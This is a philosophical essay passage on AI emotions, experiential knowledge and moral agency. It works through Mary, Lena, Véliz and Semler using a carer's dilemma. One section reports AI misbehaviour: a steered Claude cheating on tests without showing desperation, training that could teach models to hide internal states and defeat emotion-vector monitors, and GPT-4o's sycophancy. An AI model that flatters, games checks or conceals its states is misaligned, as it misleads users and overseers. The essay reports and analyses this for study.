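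The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross would accept that an emotion can exist without a body or even a conscious feeling. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), they ask whether a state does what emotions do. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to act, and it keeps doing so until the danger passes. They argue that Claude's vectors change what it writes, as any other feature of the text would, but don't reorganise how it processes information. They regard the vectors as learned concepts of emotions.

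They also object that the model has a consistent pattern for each emotion, whereas in the human brain the same emotion produces different activity in different people and situations. This objection is less convincing, because averaging over 1,200 stories would produce a consistent vector even if individual cases varied a great deal. Their point about duration is stronger. The researchers kept the steering on throughout each test, but an emotion the model produced by itself might have faded before it affected a decision.

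In *Do bots feel bad?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2026) looks for something closer to a motive. Pleasure makes a creature seek more of something and displeasure makes it seek less, and Williams finds little evidence that Claude's vectors do this. Sofroniew and colleagues steered with particular emotions, but never directly along the line from unpleasant to pleasant. Williams thinks a study by Ren and colleagues comes closer. It gave models a command to end a conversation, and they used it more often in conversations they tended to rate as making them less happy. However, the models may simply have learned which topics are inappropriate, and for that reason both ended conversations about them and rated those conversations badly.

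Williams considers work by Gilg and colleagues the best evidence so far that a model compares its options on an internal scale of value. Steering along one direction changed which tasks a Gemma model chose. But removing that direction left its ordinary choices almost unchanged, and steering had no effect on a larger Qwen model. Even a clear result would have shown only that the model ranks its options, which a bored person can do without feeling pleasure or displeasure. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise concludes that the strongest evidence concerns emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions.

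None of these critics shows that the vectors don't affect behaviour, and that effect may be enough for an engineer who wants a model to take Ana's distress into account. But the effect can easily go wrong. Steering one emotion upward made an assistant that had usually behaved well misbehave most of the time.

### Rewarding the display instead of the need

Williams notes that a painkiller can remove a headache without treating its cause. A machine motivated to reduce someone's distress may find a similar shortcut, because it can respond only to signs of distress. If changing those signs takes less effort than addressing the need behind them, the machine will be better rewarded for changing the signs.

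The food-sharing agents could not do this, because a fixed formula computed the partner's expression from its energy level, and the owner could make its partner look fed only by feeding it. Suppose the owner could eat the food and also make the partner look fed. Its total drive would then appear to be 0.05 + 0.05w, compared with 0.35 + 0.05w for passing the food. Faking gives a total that is 0.30 lower, whatever the value of w. If engineers noticed the partner starving and raised w to make the owner care more, the owner would still do better by faking as long as w applied to the partner's expression.

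Chatbots do have this option, because words can make a user feel better without helping them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later after users complained about its flattery. The updated model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

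A thumbs-up is a display of feeling. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while the reward from thumbs-up ratings scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the ratings have a share *a* of the total weight, the flattering answer wins when 2*a* > 1 − *a*, or when *a* is above a third. A signal that engineers added as a minor correction could therefore decide which answer wins.

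OpenAI's usual checks didn't catch the problem. The automated test results looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The trial was weak evidence that the model was helping people, because it measured much the same approval that the model had learned to get.

Later evidence suggests that people have trouble noticing how a model's flattery affects them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed quarrels from their own lives, flattering answers left participants surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated those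 answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. If Ana had quarrelled with her brother over their father's care, a flattering model could win her approval while making her less likely to phone her brother.

Sofroniew and colleagues found a related problem in Claude. Steering towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made the model more flattering, and steering away from them made it harsher. In one test, a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters and that they were now scared to paint. The unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and proposed that the user seal and date a painting as a test. When steered towards "loving", it called the paintings a profound gift and asked what the user would love to paint next. Warmth towards the user therefore doesn't ensure concern for their interests. The researchers suggest training models to disagree honestly and kindly,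 as a trusted adviser would, though they are unsure how best to do it.

Punishing a model for showing bad feelings carries the same risk. When the researchers steered Claude towards "desperate" on the list task, it cheated every time, but its writing showed no clear sign of desperation. A company that rewarded calm language might get a model that sounded calm but cheated as often as before. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that such training could teach a model to hide its internal states, and that this could spread to other kinds of dishonesty.

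One proposal is to monitor the model's emotion vectors while it is in use, so that a surge of desperation could prompt a person to check more closely. This should work better than reading the model's tone, provided that nobody also trains the model to keep the reading low, which would make the reading unreliable too. In *Breaking Bad*, moderate steering against the sense that a task was going badly reduced cheating, but stronger steering impaired the model, apparently because it began treating failed tests as passed.

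For a person, the safest check is a measure that the system isn't rewarded for and can't easily influence. A program that supported Ana's brother might learn from his daily ratings of how he felt, while someone outside the company checked whether he was sleeping and had taken a day off. If his ratings rose but his sleep didn't improve, the program would probably have learned to cheer him up without making his life easier.

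## What does feeling something teach that a description leaves out?

A program can record how little Ana's brother sleeps, but it has never been tired. It may still have learned a lot about tiredness from medical research and from what exhausted carers have written. Those descriptions may omit things their writers could have said, in which case better records would help. But there may also be something about being tired that nobody could put into words. Philosophers have argued about this second possibility for decades, mostly by discussing an imaginary scientist called Mary.

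### Mary and the colour red

In 1982, Frank Jackson imagined a woman named Mary who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision from a black-and-white screen. She knows which wavelengths a ripe tomato reflects, what they do to the eye and brain, and why people then say "red". Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something new, namely what it is like to see red.

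Jackson used the story to attack physicalism, the doctrine that the world is entirely physical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* sets out the reasoning. Mary knew all the physical truths and then learned another truth, so the physical truths can't be the whole truth. He later gave up the argument.

Most philosophers who reject Jackson's conclusion still accept that Mary gains something, but Daniel Dennett doesn't. He imagined someone trying to trick her with a blue banana, and thought she would notice at once because a person who knew everything would have worked out how blue things would affect her. It is hard to say whether he is right, since nobody has ever known everything.

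Ana's adviser doesn't need to settle whether physicalism is true. Paul Churchland objected that Jackson's reasoning would work just as well against dualism. If minds were made of a nonphysical substance and Mary knew every fact about it, she still wouldn't know what red looks like. Howell (2007), in *The Knowledge Argument and Objectivity*, reads the argument as being about the limits of objective description, whatever it describes. If so, a machine might learn a lot about grief from brain scans and pulse readings of thousands of grieving people, but the data wouldn't give it what Mary lacked.

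### An ability in place of a fact

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis replied that Mary learns no new fact. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), Lewis argued that knowing what an experience is like means being able to remember, imagine and recognise it. On this view, Mary in her room is like someone who has read everything about cycling but never ridden a bicycle.

This reply is more encouraging for engineers, because there may be several ways to acquire an ability. Lewis accepted that, in principle, a clever enough operation on Mary's brain could let her imagine red without ever having seen it. Engineers can also test a machine for an ability, while it's much less clear how they could test it for a fact that no description can state.

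Raymont (1999), in *The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument*, defended Jackson by arguing that a person could have the ability to recognise an experience without knowing what it is like. In 1688, William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a man born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, could tell them apart by sight as soon as he gained it. Raymont argued that if he could, he was already able to recognise the look of a cube before he knew what it looked like.

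*The Ability Hypothesis* (2016) defends Lewis and Nemirow against Raymont on empirical grounds. Molyneux asked whether a person born blind who gained sight could recognize by sight the shapes they knew by touch, and the answer may well be no. In 2011 Richard Held and colleagues reported that children who had just gained sight through surgery could barely match shapes they saw to shapes they had felt.

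Nanay, in *Imagining, Recognizing and Discriminating*, proposes a different ability, the ability to tell an experience apart from any other, whether one is having it or imagining it. Someone who knows what guilt is like can tell imagining guilt from imagining grief. Claude's emotion vectors separate stories about guilt from stories about grief, but those stories are descriptions of emotions, and Nanay's ability requires experiences to distinguish.

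The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* covers other replies, including the view that Mary becomes acquainted with red and the view that she comes to know an old fact in a new way. On nearly all of these accounts, seeing the tomato improves her knowledge somehow, but none of them implies that she learns anything about right and wrong.

### Feeling pain for the first time

Guy Kahane's *Feeling pain for the very first time* (2009) presents a moral version of the story. Suppose Lena was born unable to feel pain and has learned all about it from other people. Surgery then gives her normal nerves, and she burns her hand. She seems to learn what pain is like and, at the same moment, that it is bad.

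Kahane used this to challenge internalism about practical reason, the view that what a person has reason to do depends on what they already want or would want after reflection. He argued that someone like Lena learns something about what she has reason to do, and that internalism can't explain this. Roughly, the problem is that she could have learned beforehand, from a complete description of herself, that she would want the pain to stop. If she still learns something about her reasons, those reasons seem to depend on what pain is like as well as on what she wants.

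One way to reconstruct the argument, with the question about machines in mind, has four premises:

1. Before the burn, Lena knows everything about pain that a description can convey.
2. She learns something new about pain from the burn.
3. Part of what she learns is that pain is bad.
4. No description could have taught her that.

If all four are true, a machine that has learned only from descriptions lacks a piece of moral knowledge.

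The first premise is true by assumption in the story, but it makes Lena very unlike any real person. Danziger's patients, who were born unable to feel pain, had learned about it only from what people around them happened to say and show. A language model is trained on far more text than they have read, but it still has much less information than Lena.

The second premise is plausible, though Lewis and Nemirow would say that Lena gains only an ability. That would be a problem for the third premise, because "pain is bad" is a claim that a person can believe or deny, not an ability. But Lena might gain both an ability and a belief, because once she can imagine pain, she can use that ability to judge whether it is bad.

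The third premise faces two other objections. First, Lena may learn why people avoid pain, which is a fact about psychology, without learning that they ought to avoid it. Second, people can feel pain without minding it. After certain kinds of brain damage, some people report that a pinprick hurts but don't seem bothered. If Lena's first pain were like that, it would hardly teach her that pain is bad.

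Many philosophers conclude from such cases that pain is bad only because people dislike it. Kahane (2009), in *Pain, dislike and experience*, argues that this doesn't follow. Pain that nobody minds might not be bad, even though ordinary pain is bad because of how it feels. If he is right, such cases don't refute the third premise for ordinary pain.

Mitchell (2019), in *Can Evaluativism about Unpleasant Pains meet the Normative Condition?*, contrasts feeling an unpleasant pain with calmly thinking that a burn is bad for oneself. On one theory, the pain represents something happening in the body as bad for the person. The thought also represents the burn as bad for the person, but having it isn't itself a bad experience. A machine's internal state might likewise represent an injury as bad without being unpleasant.

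Lena could learn that her own pain is bad for her without concluding that she has a reason to prevent other people's. Psychopaths feel pain too, but many of them never draw that conclusion.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Lena's parents and everyone else told her that pain is bad. People learn most of what they know from others, including their own dates of birth. Lena believed her parents for good reasons, and what they said was true, so it would be odd to deny that she knew it. A language model's training text contains the same claim many times. The burn may add an understanding of why pain is bad, which is different from knowing that it is.

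### Knowing that an act is wrong and understanding why

*Moral Testimony* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2014) gives the example of knowing a physics formula without understanding why it contains one constant rather than another. Alison Hills argued in 2009 that people can likewise know a moral truth without understanding why it is true. Suppose a wise friend tells Ana that it would be wrong to promise her father she will be home by Christmas. Ana trusts the friend, so she knows it would be wrong, but she may not understand why.

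According to Paulina Sliwa's *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Hills defines moral understanding as the ability to give moral explanations, follow other people's, and draw moral conclusions. If Ana understands that the promise is wrong because she can't be sure of keeping it and her father would stake his last weeks on it, she can work out that her brother shouldn't make it on her behalf either. If she only knows that her friend said no, she would have to ask her friend about that case too.

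*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses several reasons why it might be wrong to trust other people on moral questions. One is that people ought to gain and use moral understanding themselves, and another is that relying on others damages a person's character. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* (Altepeter) quotes Hills's remark that a virtuous person is "her own moral compass", whereas someone who relies on testimony merely has access to one.

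Hills's list of abilities doesn't include feeling. A language model can explain why a promise would be wrong, follow an objection, and apply the explanation to a case it hasn't seen, so on Hills's account it could have some moral understanding even if it feels nothing. How much it had would depend on how reliably it did these things.

Sliwa objects that Hills's account is too narrow, partly because it can't explain why first-hand experience matters to moral understanding. She thinks moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, which experience can plausibly improve. A nurse who has been a patient, for example, may notice sooner than her colleagues when a patient can't follow what a doctor is saying. But if experience matters because it improves this ability, a machine that acquired the same ability from text would understand morality just as well without the experience.

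### Experiences that nobody can preview

Ana has never lost a parent, so she is in Lena's position. The philosopher Laurie Paul named such cases transformative experiences in 2014 (*Transformative Experiences*, 1000-Word Philosophy, 2025). An experience can be transformative by giving a person knowledge they couldn't have got without it, or by changing what they care about. Having a first child, one of Paul's examples, often does both.

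Paul thinks these experiences are a problem for the usual advice to choose the option with the higher expected value. Suppose Ana scores going abroad at 25. She thinks staying is equally likely to be comforting, which she scores at 80, or harrowing, which she scores at −20. Staying then has an expected value of 30, so she should stay. But she has never sat with a dying parent. If the comfort would be worth only 60 to her, the expected value of staying falls to 20 and she should go. Her decision depends on a number that, on Paul's view, she can't know before she decides.

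Someone deciding whether to have an experience could ask people who have been through it. Gilbert's speed-dating study suggests that asking others works well when people are alike, and a machine could collect far more reports than one person could. Paul worries that a person who decides this way is living by other people's statistics and not by her own sense of what her life should be like. Paul suggests people can instead choose an experience because they want to discover what it is like.

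The reports have another weakness if caring for a parent changes what people value. A woman who would have scored those months at 20 beforehand might score them at 70 afterwards. She would be honest both times, and no amount of data determines which score Ana should use. The change can also be too gradual for anyone to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* makes this point about love, which no single coffee or dinner brings about. Ana's brother drove their father to one appointment after another and became unable to leave him without ever deciding to.

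Paul's argument applies to people at least as much as to machines. If nobody could decide well about an experience without having had it, Ana would be unfit to make her own decision, and so would almost everyone facing a first child or a first bereavement. Hardly anyone believes that, so lacking the experience can't by itself disqualify an adviser.

### What blind people know about colour

People who have never seen colour provide evidence about how much language can convey. Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults how similar words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" are in meaning. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reports that the two groups' judgments were virtually indistinguishable. The *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts reports that many blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green, and can draw causal inferences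 about colour.

Blind people seem to learn best what others have a reason to explain. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of natural things, such as bananas, and of objects whose colour has a purpose, such as stop signs, than about those of other manufactured objects. Someone can explain why a stop sign is red, but there is usually nothing to explain about a mug's colour.

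Language even conveys some associations that seem to come from the senses. Sighted people tend to say that red is heavier than yellow. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) reports that people blind from early in life say so too, though less strongly. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* reports that colour-blind people link colours with emotions much as other people do. But those participants could see some colours, so this finding is weaker evidence about what language alone conveys.

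Blind people's knowledge of how things look also has gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows, presumably because people rarely mention it. In another study, by Connolly and colleagues, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables, but they didn't find this knowledge natural to use and sorted the items into groups without it.

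### Where language models match people less well

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with language models in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales, and compared the answers with existing ratings from thousands of people. Seven scales were general, such as how good or exciting a thing is. Six concerned the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five concerned movements of body parts. When asked how much they experienced things through their senses, the models replied that they had no bodies, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience them.

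Xu and colleagues compared each model's agreement with individual people to those people's agreement with each other. The table shows on how many scales they found no clear sign that the model did worse:

| Model | General (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4's ratings of how good or bad things are correlated at 0.93 with people's average ratings. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports a correlation of only 0.58 for movements of the foot and leg. GPT-4 did as well as people on four senses, including sensations inside the body, which matter most for emotion.

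Xu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the models' trouble with movement. People may seldom describe how they move, in which case better descriptions would help, or concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. The study can't separate these explanations, but it does suggest that a little experience helps a lot. GPT-4, which had learned from images as well as text, improved most over GPT-3.5 on scales connected with vision, including touch. The two models differ in other ways too, so images may not account for all of the improvement.

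All four models date from 2023 or earlier, although the researchers report similar results for the newer DeepSeek-V3. The ratings are also a limited test, because a model that correctly rates grief as involving strong bodily sensations has learned how strong people say those sensations are. Mary could likewise have learned how people rate red without leaving her room.

Newer models show a different weakness. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, gave 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, 293 abstract nouns such as "justice" and asked for four properties or situations that each noun brought to mind. They sorted the answers into categories and compared the mix of categories for each noun with the mix in people's answers. The models gave far more word associations than people did and far fewer emotions and inner states. The best model's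 mix had a correlation of about 0.37 with people's, while the correlation between two groups of people would be about 0.97. Larger models did not match people any better.

Part of this gap may come from how the comparison was made, because the people answered in German and the models in English, and ten runs of one model probably vary less than the answers of many different people. But a second experiment with different words and different people gave almost the same result, with a best correlation of 0.33.

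When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to rate how strongly words relate to emotion, morality, touch and 11 other qualities, the best model scored 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people, and larger models did better. The models therefore contain a good deal of information about which words involve feeling, but they mostly use it only when asked. Connolly's blind participants showed a similar pattern with the colours of fruit.

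### If the missing knowledge changes a choice

Before her burn, Lena works in a clinic that has one dose of strong painkiller left and two patients who need it. She knows that the same people would pay about $20 to avoid an hour of the first patient's pain and about $400 to avoid an hour of the second's. She gives the dose to the second patient, as a doctor who had felt both pains would, so whatever she is missing doesn't change her decision in this case.

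This suggests a dilemma for anyone who thinks a decision-maker needs felt experience. Suppose two advisers have the same goals and the same descriptions, but only one has felt pain. If they sometimes choose differently, the difference will appear in records of what people choose, and a machine can learn it from those records. If they always choose the same way, a learned proxy can decide just as well without having felt pain.

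The argument is a good reply to the claim that an adviser without feelings must choose badly. But it is weaker than it seems, because a difference that could be recorded may be missing from the records we have.

Suppose the clinic's records cover only pains that last up to an hour, and people pay $1 a minute to avoid them. In one formula, the price stays at $1 a minute however long the pain lasts. In another, it rises to $3 a minute after the first hour, as the pain wears people down. Both formulas fit every record, but for ten hours of pain the first gives $600 and the second $1,680. Choosing between them would take records of longer pain, which someone would have to endure first.

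A person who has had an hour of bad pain might guess which formula is closer. That is an advantage if the guess is good, but it may not be. Nordgren's participants underrated even the social pain they had been through themselves, and Paul would say that someone who has felt one hour of pain doesn't know what ten hours are like. Felt experience probably helps most with new cases that resemble familiar ones.

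What a machine learns from data may also help it with only one kind of question. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of how strongly they experience things through their senses and movements. On a measure of how similarly the model and people organise words, its score rose from 0.19 to 0.72. The improvement carried over between languages, as training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.58. But when the researchers trained the model on sensory information in a question-and-answer format, its ratings did not improve on 5 of the 11 scales. An adviser trained on what people pay to avoid pain might likewise give poor advice about whether to wake someone.

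### Knowing when a rule should yield

Ana's father has a paid carer on some mornings, and the agency's rule is to wash every client at seven. One morning, the night notes read "awake until five". A good carer lets him sleep, because the rule exists for his comfort and waking him would defeat that purpose.

Exceptions like this are hard to learn from choices because they are rare and the records also include carers who followed the rule on bad mornings. Someone who understands the rule's purpose doesn't need a record of the exception. Hills's account of moral understanding includes this ability to draw conclusions about new cases.

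A model can learn the purpose of a rule from text. If the agency asked whether a man who had slept for two hours should be woken for a wash, most current models would probably answer no. It is harder for a model to catch the problem without being asked. The notes don't mention exhaustion, but a carer who has been kept awake all night hardly needs them to. *The Grounding Gap* suggests that a model might have learned how miserable the wash would be and still schedule it, because its instructions didn't mention feelings. But that study was about lists of words, and nobody seems to have tested this on care schedules.

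Engineers can reduce this risk without giving a machine feelings. They could prompt the program before each task to estimate how the person is likely to feel about it now. This would use the knowledge found in models' answers when someone asks them for ratings. But it would miss whatever the prompt didn't cover, such as a client who is wide awake but ashamed of being washed by a stranger.

### When no choice changes

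Even if a proxy made every choice that a person with feelings would make, many people would still think something was missing. Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms aren't moral agents because they lack experiential knowledge, which is a claim about more than the quality of their choices. Hills would say that a person who always does the right thing by relying on someone else's word falls short of virtue. This objection applies less clearly to a machine, which may not have a character.

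The complaint matters more for Ana, because if she follows an adviser that is always right, she will do the right thing without necessarily understanding why. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony gives her knowledge at best, not understanding. It adds that this doesn't make testimony bad, and that ignoring reliable advice would leave her with less knowledge and no more understanding.

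Ana may also gain understanding from advice. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes deferring to someone's verdict from working through a question with them, and argues that the second can produce moral understanding. A machine could help her work through the question by telling her that many people who left a dying parent later regretted missing ordinary evenings more than missing the death itself, and asking whether she thinks she would too. It wouldn't need to know what such an evening is like, because Ana already knows from the hundreds she has spent with her father.

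## Must whoever makes a moral decision be able to feel?

When a machine helps Ana think about her father's last months, she still makes the decision herself. Many people would object if the machine decided for her, however well it chose, because they believe that only a being with feelings can be a moral agent, able to act for moral reasons and answer for what it does. Philosophers who debate whether a machine could be a moral agent disagree about several steps in the argument, and sometimes only about what the words mean.

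### Creatures that act like us and feel nothing

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagined creatures that behave exactly as people do but have no feelings. Such a creature might give to charity or betray a friend, but it would feel no joy at saving a life and no guilt at taking one. Véliz thinks algorithms already resemble these zombies in a few respects, since they influence who gets a job and who goes to prison. Her argument that neither can be a moral agent has roughly five premises:

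1. A being can understand what it means to hurt someone only if it knows from experience what pain is like.
2. A being that feels nothing, and so lacks this understanding, can't value anything. What we call its values are items on a list, perhaps with a number for how much each one counts.
3. A being that can't value anything can't act for moral reasons.
4. A being that can't act for moral reasons isn't a moral agent.
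5. Algorithms feel nothing.

Many learned proxies can fairly be described as lists with numbers. In Véliz's view, even if an engineer estimated the weight of Ana's guilt perfectly, the machine that used the estimate still wouldn't value her father's company.

Véliz gives the example of a robot that sees a woman struggling with her shopping and offers to carry it. For a kind passer-by, the woman's aching arms are a reason to help. Véliz thinks the robot would only be following an instruction, because it has no desires and no idea how aching arms feel. She doesn't require a helper to have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they know what other pains are like.

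Psychopaths seem to be a problem for her view, since they feel pain but often disregard other people's. She replies that the capacity to feel pleasure and pain is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient, and that guilt and compassion may be necessary too.

Part of Véliz's argument is out of date. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and one of her examples was software that finds poor people who might pay for a nearly worthless degree. Current chatbots often change an answer when a user gives them a reason. Véliz could reply that they do this only because they were trained to, but Ana also got many of her dispositions from her upbringing. That leaves Véliz's claim that a machine can't treat something as a reason unless it feels.

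In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised a related worry about weapons. They imagined a racist who joins the army in a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnic group. He obeys every rule and shoots only legitimate targets, but something is still wrong with sending him. They argue that an autonomous weapon has a similar fault, because it doesn't act for the right reasons either. If they are right, there would be an objection to letting a machine decide even if it made no mistakes.

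The comparison isn't exact, because the racist has a bad reason and the weapon may have none. People don't mind that a smoke alarm doesn't care about the family it wakes. They seem to want good motives mainly when a decision expresses an attitude towards someone, as killing a person does and leaving a dying father might.

### Agency without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders took the opposite view in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), which defends a "mind-less morality". They count a system as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. Such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. By this definition, a program that learned to fill a care company's rooms, and moved Ana's father into one against his interests, would be a moral agent.

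This definition is practical because it would let an inspector say that the program had done wrong, and have it modified or switched off, without first settling whether it had a mind. Floridi and Sanders distinguish accountability from responsibility. In their view, an agent is accountable for an action if it is the source of that action, but responsible only if it also had the right intentions.

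Véliz rejects this separation. She thinks that calling something a moral agent already means treating it as a fit target for praise or blame, and that a system's ability to act without human help is no evidence that it is one, since a tornado can do the same. Floridi and Sanders could answer that a tornado doesn't learn. But much of this disagreement is about the term "moral agent". Neither side claims that the care company's program deserves blame or denies that it caused the harm. Floridi and Sanders's definition doesn't determine who should answer for what happened to Ana's father.

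Other critics of Véliz point to companies and universities. When a company pollutes a river, people say the company decided to do it and blame the company itself, although it has no feelings apart from those of its members. If a company really is a moral agent, feeling isn't necessary for moral agency. But a company has people in it, and their feelings may be what lets it act for moral reasons, whereas a machine might contain no feelings at all.

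### Semler's defence of agents without consciousness

Jen Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) offers the most thorough reply. Unlike Floridi and Sanders, who loosen the definition, Semler accepts that a moral agent must act for moral reasons and be capable of responsibility. She argues that a being could have each of the four capacities this seems to require without having any experiences.

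A moral agent must be able to act intentionally, which on the standard view requires beliefs, desires and intentions. A person can believe that Switzerland is a country without feeling anything. Desires are a harder case because wanting something often comes with a feeling. But Semler, like many philosophers, defines a desire by its role in combining with beliefs to produce action. Someone who wants a marker to write on a whiteboard may feel nothing in particular about it.

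The agent also needs moral concepts, including the concept of pain. A being that had never felt pain could still know that people want it to stop, that it changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for the being to know its obligations.

A moral agent must also respond to moral reasons. Semler imagines Aleks, who can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer way that wouldn't. To respond to the moral reasons here, he has to notice the bystander, count the injury against the short way, and be ready to choose differently if the facts change. Véliz says an agent can change course for a reason only if it feels that reason's pull. Semler answers that people often do what they think is right when they feel no pull, or when their feelings pull the other way. She says that if we learned someone had made a series of good and flexible decisions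 without any feeling, we wouldn't conclude that he had failed to respond to reasons.

Semler gives Purves, Jenkins and Strawser the same answer, that a being acts for a moral reason if it believes helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and therefore helps. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argue that nobody can reduce moral judgment to rules and program it into a machine. Semler replies that this difficulty concerns programming and leaves open whether a machine without consciousness could deliberate in some other way.

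The last capacity is moral understanding, which Véliz claims requires some experience of pain. Semler doubts that a little experience contributes as much to moral understanding as Véliz suggests. Someone who has been sad can't infer from that sadness what severe depression is like, and a depressed friend might reasonably resent the attempt. Nobody knows what an octopus feels, but people can understand that it is wrong to make one suffer.

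The octopus example is weaker than it looks, since people may well think an octopus's suffering is bad because they know their own is, even if the two feel quite different. Danziger's patients, who were born unable to feel pain, seem to have relied on other feelings in the same way. So Semler's examples show that a person can understand a great deal beyond their own experience, but not that someone could do so with no experience to start from. She accepts that this part of her case is speculative because no such being exists.

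Véliz also relies on Hume's view that belief alone doesn't move anyone to act. Semler can accept this if a desire doesn't have to be felt. She adds that a machine with no pleasures of its own might want more for other people than for itself. The simulated agents that shared food had something like this, since their own drive included a term for their partner's hunger, though Véliz would call that term another number on a list.

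Their disagreement is therefore about what it takes to value something. If valuing Ana's father means protecting his interests and giving up other goals for them, a machine could do it, and the premise that a being without feelings can't value anything is false. If it means minding what happens to him, then by definition a machine that feels nothing can't do it. But then Véliz must also show that nobody can act for a moral reason without minding. Kant's philanthropist, who has lost all sympathy and helps from duty, may be a counterexample, although he still feels his own sorrow.

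Anand Vaidya (2024) challenges Véliz from another direction. He holds that some emotions are judgments that a machine could make. If guilt is the judgment that one has wronged somebody, a machine that made this judgment would have guilt, even if it felt nothing. Véliz would have to reply that the judgment alone isn't guilt, or that what matters about guilt is how it feels. Vaidya's view also has the judgment theory's problem with the frightened airline passenger.

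In her thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that existing systems are not moral agents because they lack the mental states that intentional action requires and have only minimal moral competence. She and Véliz therefore agree about those systems, but they disagree about whether a better machine could qualify as a moral agent without feeling anything.

### Advice from someone with a life

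*Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) reaches Véliz's conclusion by a different argument, and its main example is close to Ana's case. Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If they stop, he will probably die and his organs could save three people. Adam can't decide, so he downloads an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethicists would advise. He does what it suggests and sleeps well.

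Sparrow expects most readers to find Adam's behaviour shallow. He compares Adam with two people who don't seem shallow: Brian, who uses an app to calculate the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a good garage decide how to repair his car. Anyone competent could do Brian's sums for him, but Adam's dilemma is his own to resolve. If he later thinks he chose wrongly, he will feel remorse for his own decision, and the app's reliability won't console him.

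Adam would be just as shallow if, instead of using the app, he phoned a wise aunt, did as she said and thought no more about it. So the example mainly shows what is wrong with handing over a moral decision. Sparrow agrees that nobody escapes responsibility by taking advice from a person.

Sparrow's specific objection to machines concerns moral authority. Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he holds that the weight of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person who gives it. Words that are profound from someone who has suffered can be banal when printed on a tea towel. Sparrow argues that a machine can't stand behind its words, because it has no life that guilt could ruin or forgiveness could change. He adds that it lacks a face or body expressive enough for us to tell real remorse from pretence.

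This explains why Ana learns more than the words alone convey when a friend who gave up her own career for a dying mother, and knows what she lost, says she would do it again. The requirement of a face and body is less convincing, since a memoir by someone Ana has never seen could affect her in the same way. If a machine found her that memoir, the authority would belong to the memoir's author.

A life story can also give an adviser more authority than they deserve, since coming through a hardship can make people harsher, as it did in Ruttan's studies. Ana could reasonably ask whether the people an adviser had helped were still glad, years later, that they had listened, even though Sparrow thinks it makes no sense to measure the reliability of moral advice the way we would measure a mechanic's.

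### Where competence isn't enough

Semler's second position partly supports people who would rather not have a machine decide. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) imagines a machine that really is a moral agent but isn't conscious. She argues that we should still sometimes care whether such a machine or a person makes a moral decision, because she thinks some decisions call for more than moral agency.

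Semler's thesis contrasts two cases. In one, a mechanic has to decide whether to move Mel up the queue because Mel's cat is sick. It hardly matters whether the mechanic is a person, as long as Mel gets a fair hearing. In the other, a military commander has to decide whether to send Eleanor on an operation that might kill her. Semler thinks Eleanor has reason to want a human commander, even if a machine would weigh the same facts.

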